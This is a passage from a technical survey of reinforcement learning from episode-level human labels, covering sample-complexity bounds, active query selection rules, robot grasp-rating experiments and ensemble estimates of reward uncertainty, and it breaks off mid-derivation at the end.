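1. The agent picks a value function $f$ and a reward function $R$ together. It maximises the value that $f$ predicts for the start state, minus penalties for violating the Bellman equation and for failing to match past labels.
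2. It finds the policy $\pi$ that always takes the action with the highest value under $f$.
3. It runs $H$ episodes. In episode $h$ it follows $\pi$ for the first $h$ steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. It receives one label for each episode.

Switching rules at different points helps separate the steps. For example, an episode that switches after three steps and one that switches after four follow the same rule until the fourth action.

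No log exists at the start, so the bound must use a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on one. Coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for every policy under consideration. The agent doesn't need to know this dataset. Suppose a robot's camera can produce endless different images, but each image shows one of ten underlying situations and depends only on that situation. If the robot has four actions, the coverability is at most 40.

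The agent needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ measures the size of the function classes. This is only about $H$ times the bound for a standard algorithm that sees every reward. The bound again requires that the classes contain the true reward and the best value function, and can represent the result of each planning step. It does not cover computing time, which may be long because the first stage is a hard optimisation problem.

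If the transitions are deterministic, the agent can drop the separate reward function. The reward for a step then equals the value of the action taken minus the value of the next state, so a value function implies a reward for every step:

$$R^f(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[f_h(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a} f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)\Big].$$

The agent fits this sum to the labels, uses an optimistic estimate of the start state's value, and runs one episode per round. It only needs a function class that contains the optimal value function, but the horizon factor in the bound rises from $H^3$ to $H^4$, and the measure of coverability can be larger.

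### Fitting the reward before exploring

Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which the simpler approach, fitting a reward function to the labels and then exploring as if it were correct, never works. The first action makes no difference, and the agent has two candidate reward functions.

| | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
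| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An episode ending with B is worth 0.39 under both candidates. If the agent has only used B, both candidates fit its data perfectly, and the fitting method may return the alternative. If it does, the agent uses B again, because B is the better action under the alternative. The agent then learns nothing new and loses 0.01 in every episode, however many it runs.

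The agent in this example is already optimistic, but only about values. It considers every value function that roughly agrees with the fitted rewards and acts on the one that predicts the highest value. That function predicts 0.59 for the episode and also favours B. The correct value function agrees even less with the fitted rewards, so the agent can't exclude the misleading function without also excluding the correct one.

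Choosing the reward and the values together avoids the trap. The true rewards fit the data as well as the alternative does, and they predict 0.40 for ending with A, more than the 0.39 that the alternative predicts for B. Once the agent has enough data to reject the inflated prediction of 0.59, it tries A, and the resulting labels support the true rewards.

The failure occurs only if the fitting method always breaks the tie the wrong way, so engineers may seldom see it in such a pure form. Still, it shows that an agent loses useful information when it keeps only a single best estimate. An agent that considered the two candidates equally likely would expect 0.39 from either action, so it would lose nothing in expectation by trying A, and the result would help show which candidate is right.

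### Rewards that cancel

Even the best algorithm sometimes can't manage with episode labels. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem with two steps and known transitions in which an agent must find a secret direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. It chooses a direction $a$ from a long list, and the next state records that choice. The product $\langle a, v\rangle$ measures how similar the two directions are and equals 1 when they are the same. The rewards are

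$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\, 0) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

In the total, the similarity cancels:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\,0).$$

The constant $b$ is large enough that the last term is zero for every direction on the list except the secret one, $v$. With $b = 2/3$, $v$ is worth 7/9 and all the others are worth 2/3. An agent that sees only totals can't tell whether it is getting closer, so it has to search the whole list. The list can contain about $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, which is more than 600 million when $d = 100$.

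An agent that sees the rewards separately needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, because it can use $r_2$ alone, which reveals how similar each guess was. The exponential result doesn't contradict the general bound, because coverability in this problem is as large as the number of directions. With step rewards, the simple form of the reward function makes up for poor coverability, but episode labels can hide that form.

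### When every step must succeed

The results for sums also don't hold when a person accepts an episode only if nothing went wrong. The soup delivery that scored 0 after any spill is an example. Ren and Xie study the extreme case, where each step either succeeds or fails and the outcome is the product of the step results.

Their example works like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps one of two actions is right, and the label is 1 only if all $H$ are right. Every action leads to the same next state, so the agent can't see a mistake when it happens. With 20 steps, a log of random actions contains a success about once in 1,048,576 episodes, and every failure looks the same. Ren and Xie proved that the expected loss from $n$ labelled episodes is, for some combination, at least

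$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big).$$

With 20 steps, the loss is at least 1/8 until the log has more than 262,144 episodes, and this number doubles with each extra step. Labels on each step would reveal the correct combination of actions in a single episode, because a failed step shows that the other action is right. Letting the agent choose which combinations to try hardly helps, since each failure rules out only one.

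Step coverage is still 2 in this problem. The inequality that made step coverage sufficient applies to sums of errors, and the outcome here is no longer a sum. Ren and Xie identify two quantities that must stay moderate for the barrier to disappear. The first, $\kappa$, measures how much of a difference between reward functions survives in the outcomes:

$$\kappa = \max_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]},$$

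where $R(\tau; r)$ is the outcome of trajectory $\tau$ under the step rewards $r$. For the lock, $\kappa$ is at least $H\,2^{H-1}$, about 10.5 million with 20 steps. The second, $\chi$, is the corresponding ratio for planning and measures how much a difference in step rewards shrinks when the agent calculates values. In all-or-nothing tasks, a step matters only in proportion to the chance that every later step succeeds. If that chance is always at least one half, $\chi$ is at most 4.

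The outcome must also follow a known rule that combines each step's reward with the value of the rest of the episode and is linear in that value. Under these conditions, the number of episodes that a generalised version of OPAC needs grows with the larger of $\kappa H^2 C$ and $\chi H^4$. Sums satisfy the conditions with $\chi = 1$.

If each label depends only on an episode's best moment, and every logged episode ends in the same perfect step, the labels are all equal and give no information about earlier steps. Summing rewards only up to the first failure also loses a lot of information. In Ren and Xie's example, a ten-step episode that earns 1, 1 and −1 before the count stops gets the same score as one that earns 0.1 at every step.

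One successful episode is enough for the lock, so a better log removes the difficulty. If the logging policy chose the right action 95% of the time, about 36% of 20-step episodes would succeed. More detailed labels also help. For example, the person could say separately whether each group of five steps was entirely right. Random actions get a given group right in about one of every 32 episodes, so about 150 episodes would probably contain at least one success for each of the four groups.

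### Labelling segments

Collecting a verdict on each of $m$ equal segments, as Du and colleagues did, reduces the exponential factor that comes from saturation. There is also a smaller effect in the other direction. Once verdicts stop saturating, a verdict on a shorter segment is just as noisy but reflects a smaller part of the return. Apart from other terms, the lower bound on regret grows nearly as

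$$\sqrt{m}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\Big).$$

In their experiment, episodes had 100 steps and $r_{\max}$ was 0.5, which gives the following values.

| Verdicts per episode | Factor in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 332 |
| 10 | 39 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 13 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 segments, after which the person gives many more labels for little gain. The huge first value, for one verdict per episode, applies only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes, because the theorem doesn't cover this problem in shorter runs. An agent can never lose more than 100 in one episode.

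The experiment was far shorter. In each state, one of the five actions led to a rewarding state with probability 0.9, while the others did so with probability 0.1. Regret still rose steeply with fewer verdicts, as described earlier.

For summed scores, the main terms of Du and colleagues' bounds do not depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound is the $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$ given earlier, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$. If every step adds independent noise, the scores for an episode's segments add up to the same total, with the same noise, as a single score for the whole episode. The agent therefore learns nothing more about how good the episode was as a whole when its segments are scored separately.

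Segment scores give the agent more information about how the total divides among the steps, which helps it predict the totals of episodes it hasn't tried. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$, so they don't rule out this benefit. For example, in Ren and Xie's chain with independent noise at each step, scoring $m$ segments would cut the number of episodes needed from about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ to about $H^3/(m\varepsilon^2)$.

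In Du and colleagues' simulations with summed scores, regret over 1,000 episodes stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones. The agent had only 15 rewards to tell apart, and a task with thousands might benefit more.

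## Choosing which episodes a person labels

The label counts so far assume that a person labels every episode. A robot can often run far more episodes than anyone has time to watch, so most may go unlabelled. Paul Christiano described this setting in a 2016 blog post, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward for only some episodes but should do well in all of them. Either each episode gets a label with a fixed probability, or the agent requests labels for episodes it chooses. The aim is to use fewer labels without needing many more episodes.

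A person may need to label only a small fraction of the episodes. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, although people compared short clips instead of labeling whole episodes.

### What unlabelled episodes add

If the episodes to label are chosen at random or by the agent, a missing label gives the agent no information about the reward. If the person chooses, silence can be evidence. For example, when a garden owner speaks up only when annoyed, silence suggests that the courier did not annoy them. In either case, the agent can still use an unlabelled episode to learn where actions lead. It can also score the episode with its current reward estimate and use it as practice, or keep it as a candidate for a later query.

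Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, separate these contributions for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. A person labels the rewards of a few steps, and a cautious reward model fills in the rest. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features, then with high probability the final policy's loss is at most

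$$\Gamma + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

The term $\Gamma$ depends on the recorded steps, whether or not they have labels, so more unlabelled recordings can shrink it. The other term averages $\sigma(s,a)$, the reward model's uncertainty about a step, over the steps that the best policy $\pi^*$ would take. Only labels can reduce this uncertainty. In the same term, $\alpha$ is a confidence margin and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

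An agent can do all its exploring before anyone labels anything. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the agent explores without a reward, then asks a person to label single steps from its recordings as good or bad. It chooses all the steps before it gets any labels. Each new step is the one on which two possible response models can differ most while still nearly agreeing on the steps already chosen. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs about $H d^2$ labels, where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of possible response models.

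That number doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, the allowed loss, whereas the worst case for episode labels grew as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The difference comes partly from labelling steps rather than whole episodes, and partly from a strong assumption that every step is worth exactly 0 or 1 and that each answer is right with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Once the agent has identified which steps are worth 1, no error remains. The agent can also reuse its recordings for a new task and ask only the new questions.

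### Rules for choosing a query

The simplest rule is to pick the episode whose return the agent is least sure of. With a Gaussian belief, the variance of the predicted return is $\phi^\top C\phi$, where $\phi$ holds the episode's features and $C$ is the covariance of the reward weights.

A second rule picks the label with the greatest expected information about the reward, which is the expected fall in the belief's entropy:

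$$I(\tau) = \text{Ent}(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid \tau, b)\,\text{Ent}\big(B(b,\tau,y)\big), \qquad \text{Ent}(b) = -\sum_i b_i \log_2 b_i.$$

For numerical scores with Gaussian errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + \phi^\top C\phi/\sigma^2)$, so the two rules choose the same episode if $\sigma^2$ is the same for every episode. They can choose different episodes when the labels are verdicts, because a saturated verdict provides little information even when the return is very uncertain.

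A third rule picks the label with the greatest expected improvement in the decision:

$$\text{Gain}(\tau) = \sum_y P(y \mid \tau, b)\,\max_\pi V^{\pi}\big(B(b,\tau,y)\big) - \max_\pi V^{\pi}(b),$$

where $V^{\pi}(b)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under belief $b$. The gain is zero if the same policy is best after every possible label.

Suppose the courier has recordings of three trips, one along the road, one through the garden and one through an orchard, and the person has time to label only one. The road is worth 6. The garden is worth 10 or −10, as before. The orchard is worth 4 if its owner does not mind and −30 if the owner does, and labels for it are right 95% of the time. The courier thinks each owner is as likely to mind as not.

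| Recording | Variance of the return | Information in the label | Gain per later morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Garden | 100 | 0.53 bits | 1 |
| Orchard | 289 | 0.71 bits | 0 |

Both uncertainty rules choose the orchard, but it is worth at most 4, so the courier would take the road whatever the orchard's label. A good label for the garden would raise its expected reward to 8, which is 2 more than the road's. This happens half the time, so the garden label gains 1 per morning on average. If the person values the effort of labelling at 5, asking for the garden label is worthwhile when more than five mornings remain.

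Asking about the episode whose label is hardest to predict is a shortcut that can select an uninformative label. If road labels are good half the time for reasons unrelated to the route, they will always be as unpredictable as a coin toss. Once the courier's belief about the garden reaches 0.9, the garden label is good with probability 0.82, which makes it easier to predict than the road label. The shortcut would then select the road label, from which the courier learns nothing.

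The decision rule has two drawbacks. The agent must replan for every possible label of every candidate episode, so a thousand recordings with two possible labels each need about two thousand plans. The agent also looks only one label ahead. With the 75% accurate garden labels considered earlier, labels for two separate garden trips would together gain 0.625 per later morning, but the agent would never ask for either because a single label gains nothing.

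### Rating a robot's grasps

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, built a robot that decides for itself when to ask for a rating. It describes each episode by a few measured features, called the outcome, and predicts the person's rating with a Gaussian process, as described earlier. The prediction for an outcome $o$ has a mean $\mu(o)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(o)$. Learning alternates between acting and asking:

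1. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. It finds the outcome, rated or unrated, that scores highest on a selection rule.
3. If the person has already rated that outcome, it stops asking for now.
4. Otherwise it asks only if $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta} > \lambda$, where $\beta$ is the estimated variance of the person's rating errors. It then repeats the episode for the person, updates the model with the new rating and returns to step 2.
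5. When it has stopped asking, it improves its policy using the predicted ratings of the whole batch.

The threshold $\lambda$ prevents the robot from asking about differences that might just be noise in the ratings. The policy-learning method limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that old ratings stay relevant to new episodes.

The selection rules came from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements. Suppose the best rating so far is 700. The robot predicts 690 for one new grasp, with a standard deviation of 50, and 400 for another, with a standard deviation of 200. The probability-of-improvement rule selects the first grasp because it has a 42% chance of beating 700, compared with 7% for the second. An upper-confidence rule that adds two standard deviations to each prediction selects the second, because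 it scores 800 and the first scores 790.

Daniel and colleagues compared such rules on a simulated five-joint arm that had to learn 100 control parameters to reach a target. The reward was 1,000 minus 100 times the distance from the target, and a program supplied ratings with a random error of standard deviation 20. The upper-confidence rule used especially many ratings. Probability of improvement used the fewest and had the lowest final reward, though the differences in final reward were small. Learning was similar when a person supplied the ratings instead of the program.

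Raising the threshold reduced the number of requests, and performance was stable up to $\lambda = 1.3$. Moving from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the requests and moderately affected performance, which was deteriorating by $\lambda = 2$. A tenfold change in the threshold made learning fail. Stopping whenever the top outcome already had a rating, as in step 3, also saved many requests and did not affect the final reward.

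Another test compared learning from ratings with inverse reinforcement learning, which inferred a reward from demonstrations. The arm had to pass through one or two given points, and the demonstrations passed within 0.1 units of them. The table gives the average reward of the best policy found.

| Method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, one point | 995 | 999 | 999 |
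| Demonstrations, one point | 983 | 977 | 984 |
| Ratings, two points | 971 | 998 | 999 |
| Demonstrations, two points | 994 | 996 | 996 |

Ratings did worse than demonstrations only with five interactions on the harder task. Adding demonstrations helped little, perhaps because the demonstrations slightly missed the points. The comparison counts a rating and a demonstration as one interaction each, although demonstrating a movement usually takes more effort than rating one.

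The real robot had to pick up a small, 350-gram cardboard box with its five-fingered hand. It had no camera, and the only features were the forces at its fingertips. A person rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, each of which lasted 150 episodes.

| Trial | Ratings requested | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4% |
| 2 | 12 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% |

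In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 episodes. The robot could no longer reproduce its good grasps, and its performance dropped. The grasps it tried next produced unfamiliar forces, so the model's uncertainty rose above the threshold and the robot asked for more ratings until it found another way to hold the box. A fixed schedule of questions would not have adjusted to the fault.

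For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple reward based on total fingertip force. The robot also learned to lift the box with this reward, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The human rater could easily take orientation into account.

The robot also learned to grasp a second object, a wooden pestle, using only the six ratings from the first trial. The pestle needed different finger positions but similar forces, so a reward model based on forces still applied. This was a single run with an object of similar size, and success depended on a good choice of features.

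### Asking only when the policy might change

Probability of improvement favors outcomes likely to be rated highly, without considering how a rating would change the policy. In their later paper, Daniel and colleagues replaced it with expected policy divergence. For each candidate episode, the robot computes its next policy under the current reward model. It then computes what that policy would be if the episode's rating were somewhat above or below its prediction, and measures how much the two policies differ. The robot requests a rating if the expected difference exceeds a threshold.

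On the simulated arm, the new rule reached a similar reward with fewer ratings and stopped selecting episodes for rating after about 400 episodes, when the policy had settled. Probability of improvement kept selecting them. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, the new rule did slightly better with less than half as many ratings. A real robot then learned the swing-up in all three trials with about eight ratings each, though the researchers did the rating.

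This rule measures change rather than improvement, so it would value a label that made the courier switch between two equally good routes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that seeks information about its policy's regret. The agent chooses a starting point and asks an expert for a demonstration from there. It picks the starting point whose demonstration it expects to reveal most about whether, in each state, its own choice is at least as good as each alternative action, slightly worse or much worse.

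They also show that earlier rules can select uninformative states. In one example, a state has one action worth either 5 or 7 and another worth 1, so the best choice is obvious. In a second state, two actions are each worth 2 or 3, so the best choice is unclear. A rule based on uncertainty about how often the expert takes each action gives the obvious state a score of 1.0 and the unclear state 0.86, so it selects the obvious one. Another rule selects states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. In a grid with a "jail" that no action could leave, it chose the jail for every demonstration, which provided no useful information.

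A decision-focused rule can help when only part of the world matters for the decision. In a 10 × 10 grid with two starting squares, a regret rule that gives more weight to states the agent expects to visit reached zero regret within 50 queries. The unweighted regret rule did clearly worse, as did a rule that selects queries for information about the whole reward function. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the reward and regret rules did about equally well. The results come from 16 random problems of each kind.

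Bajgar and colleagues proved a finite upper bound on the expected number of queries, but the bound is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and accuracy settings like those in the 10 × 10 test, it exceeds a trillion queries.

The same principle can guide the choice of episode scores. If a policy has expected visit counts $d$, a score for an episode with counts $\phi$ reduces the variance of that policy's predicted value by

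$$\frac{(d^\top C\phi)^2}{\phi^\top C\phi + \sigma^2}.$$

This follows from the Gaussian update given earlier. A score helps to evaluate a policy only if the agent's error about the score is correlated with its error about the policy's value. The orchard score, for example, would leave the garden's value as uncertain as before.

This is difficult because the agent doesn't yet know which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues address this in SURE, which uses an analogous formula for labels on single steps. SURE treats the most valuable steps under the current reward model as temporary targets, which change as labels arrive, and requests labels for uncertain steps from which the agent could reach them. In tests on several kinds of task, SURE performed almost as well as an agent with every reward labelled, using few labels. An earlier paper, *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), studied the harder case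 in which the agent can't keep the labels to fit a reward model, so each label has to improve the policy directly.

Some recent methods still rely mainly on uncertainty. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent queries a crowd after an episode about only its most uncertain actions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling to language models, acquiring labels for some of the model's tasks during training.

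### Weighing a question against its cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the decision rule to questions a household assistant can ask before it acts, using dialogue instead of episode labels. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to write several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for the question and answer, is better than acting now.

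In one test, an assistant had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users in its examples. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, REVOIR roughly matched the assistant that always asked, using one eleventh of the questions.

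A second test used ambiguous factual questions. A version of REVOIR that sought information about the user's intent gave answers of similar quality but asked noticeably more questions. Some of the information it gained made no difference to the answer.

Asking was also less valuable when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Similarly, if an agent will receive an episode label anyway and a poor episode does little harm, it may be better for the agent to act and learn from the label than to interrupt the person first.

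REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. The tests also used simulated users, which don't get tired of questions as people might. Human annotators did agree with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

### Choosing what to ask about, and how

An agent can also ask about one feature of the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with demonstrations, in which people often attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but not notice how close it gets to a person. The method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes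 that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair for the information it expects to gain from the answer. Most of the uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the robot focuses its questions on those. In simulation, the learned reward performed 13.0% better on average than with standard active learning after five comparisons, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one configuration.

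In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also tested explanations that told participants which feature to focus on. The revised belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but some participants disliked considering one feature in isolation.

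In simulations, this focus had a drawback when only one feature had been neglected. Performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then fell, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. A similar instruction could help someone labelling episodes, but the label model would have to account for it. If the agent asks a person to judge only whether the robot spilled anything, it shouldn't treat a "good" label as approval of the robot's speed.

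A learner can also choose what form of answer to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses among approvals, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and other formats while it learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. None of these formats is a label for a whole episode. The robot groups similar states and asks more often about states in groups where recent answers contradicted its model. It then picks a format based on how likely the person is to answer, how much effort the answer takes and how well its model has learned from that format before, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried.

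In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections were the most efficient single format, but they require a person to watch constantly. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task. In the simulations, all answers were accurate and the robot had the effort and response rate for every format in advance, so the method could save less effort in practice.

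### Do chosen queries beat random ones?

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people whose answers closely follow the assumed label model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method that asks for comparisons where its reward estimates disagree. With simulated answers, it matched or beat the other algorithms on most of 12 tasks, though it did much worse on two. On comparisons labelled by a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones.

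The method was designed for a single annotator, so disagreement among the crowd may explain part of this result. Another possible reason is that the comparisons a model predicts least confidently are often close calls for people too, so a label model that assumes equally reliable answers would overestimate the value of asking about them. Daniel and colleagues' experiments don't show whether selection rules do better than random choice, because they compared the rules only with one another and with rating every episode.

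Labels on randomly chosen episodes can also be used to estimate how often the agent succeeds. If a person labels 50 random episodes from the current policy and calls 40 of them good, the estimated success rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the agent instead asks mostly about episodes it is unsure about, the share labelled good will be a misleading estimate of its success rate. It may therefore be worth reserving some labels for random episodes even when the selection rule works well.

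## Representing reward uncertainty with neural networks

The belief updates described so far need a short list of candidate rewards or a known set of features. A reward model that reads camera images or text is usually a large neural network, sometimes with billions of weights, and each setting of those weights is a different candidate reward function. There are too many candidates to apply Bayes' rule to all of them, so researchers instead train several networks, or keep a distribution over a small part of one network, and measure uncertainty by how much the predictions vary.

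### Training an ensemble on episode labels

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task separately. To train one on episode labels, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Create $M$ networks with different random starting weights.
2. Give each network the labelled episodes in a different order, or a random sample of them drawn with replacement.
3. Have each network predict a reward for every step, and adjust its weights until the sums of its predictions match the labels. For good-or-bad verdicts, the sum first passes through the logistic curve.
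4. For a new episode $\tau$, collect the $M$ predicted returns $G_1(\tau), \dots, G_M(\tau)$.

The mean of the predictions serves as the estimate and their standard deviation, or spread, as the uncertainty:

$$\bar G(\tau) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m(\tau), \qquad u(\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(G_m(\tau)-\bar G(\tau)\big)^2}.$$

The networks all fit the labelled episodes, so their predictions should be similar there. Elsewhere the labels constrain them less, and their different initial weights can lead to different predictions. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill et al., 2025) treats each network as roughly one sample from a posterior with an implicit prior.

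Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in their 2017 work on comparisons of short clips. They trained each network on a random resample of the comparisons, then rescaled and averaged the networks' outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this selection method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some tasks.

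Unlike comparisons, episode labels fix the absolute level of returns. Adding 100 to every return changes no comparison, so two networks can fit the same comparisons equally well and predict returns that differ by 100. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that a large spread may therefore be meaningless, and that absolute ratings avoid this problem. But episode labels don't determine how the return is divided among the steps. If one network gives two steps rewards of 2 and 5 and another gives them 4 and 3, the spread is 1.4 for each step but zero for the return. Measuring the spread on whole episodes is therefore safer than adding up the spreads of their steps.

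The spread is also a rough estimate when there are few networks. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with five networks, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

### Cheaper approximations

Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so most methods share one large network and vary a small part of it. Some attach several small output networks, called heads, to it. Others train several sets of small adjustments to its weights, or randomly switch off some of its units for each prediction.

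A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. The body turns an episode into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top z$. The Gaussian approximation described earlier for verdicts then applies to $\theta$ alone:

$$\bar G = \hat\theta^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the covariance of the weights. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the head has only about 512 parameters. The approximation ignores any uncertainty about the body. If the body gives a clean fold and a torn shirt the same $z$, no distribution over the last layer can separate them.

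*RewardUQ* (2026) tested four of these methods on language-model comparisons and found that none was consistently best. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of heads on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the method, and methods with a frozen body did much better when that body had already learned to model rewards. The paper measured the accuracy and calibration of the predictions, but not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

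### When all the networks make the same mistake

Suppose all of a courier robot's labelled garden trips took place in dry weather. Every network may learn that the garden path is good and predict the same high return for a wet day, when the robot would churn up the lawn. The spread of their predictions would then be small, because the networks learned from the same data and generalise in similar ways.

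Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let each network's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two networks' errors. If the networks have no constant biases of their own,

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac1M + \frac{M-1}{M}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[u^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

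For ten networks with $\sigma = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9, the mean is typically wrong by 0.95, while the spread is only about 0.32. With no correlation, the two numbers roughly swap, so the spread is large although the mean is fairly accurate. Adding more networks reduces only the part of the error that they do not share. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four language reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors would look like errors shared by all four, so the true figure may be higher.

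No calculation on the networks' scores can reveal an error they all share. If every network overrates an episode by 3, the scores are the same as they would be if the episode were worth 3 more. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a person's label for that episode.

Several methods try to keep the networks different from one another. *RewardUQ* penalises its heads for moving far from their random starting weights. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which trains drones, resets ensemble members during training because they otherwise tend to converge on similar predictions. These steps can make a lack of data easier to detect.

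### Bonus, penalty and trigger

Agents use the spread in three ways. An exploring agent adds it to the reward, a cautious agent subtracts it, and an agent that can ask for help uses it to decide when to ask:

$$\text{bonus: } \bar G + c\,u, \qquad \text{penalty: } \bar G - \lambda u^2, \qquad \text{trigger: ask if } u > \bar u.$$

The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the bonus and the penalty, and $\bar u$ is a threshold. The table applies these rules to three networks' predictions for two episodes, with $c = 1$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\bar u = 2$.

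| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted returns | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 5, 9 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 |
| Spread | 1 | 4 |
| With bonus | 7 | **9** |
| With penalty | **5.75** | 1 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

The bonus favours B, which might be excellent and from whose label the agent would learn more, while the penalty favours A. A bonus makes sense only if somebody will label what the agent tries, because otherwise the agent may pursue the reward model's mistakes. *UBP2* (2026), for example, plans with ensembles of reward, transition and value models while a person is giving feedback, then switches to an ordinary learned policy after the feedback budget runs out and the uncertainty has fallen.

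In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) added the bonus at every step. They trained three networks on comparisons and shrank $c$ over time so that the agent gradually stopped exploring. They tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher. With 10,000 comparisons, the bonus raised the success rate on a sweeping task from 80% to 100%. With 5,000, it raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 94% to 99%. Each task had only five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

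*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used an ensemble of heads to help choose which of a language model's answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Part of the gain came from updating the model continually as comparisons arrived. A larger language model, rather than people, made the comparisons. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier formulas for the exploration bonus can instead push a language model back towards answers that were already likely before training.

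**Being careful.** Hahami and colleagues derive the penalty by imagining an adversary who can shift the belief towards lower rewards but pays for every shift. The resulting value is

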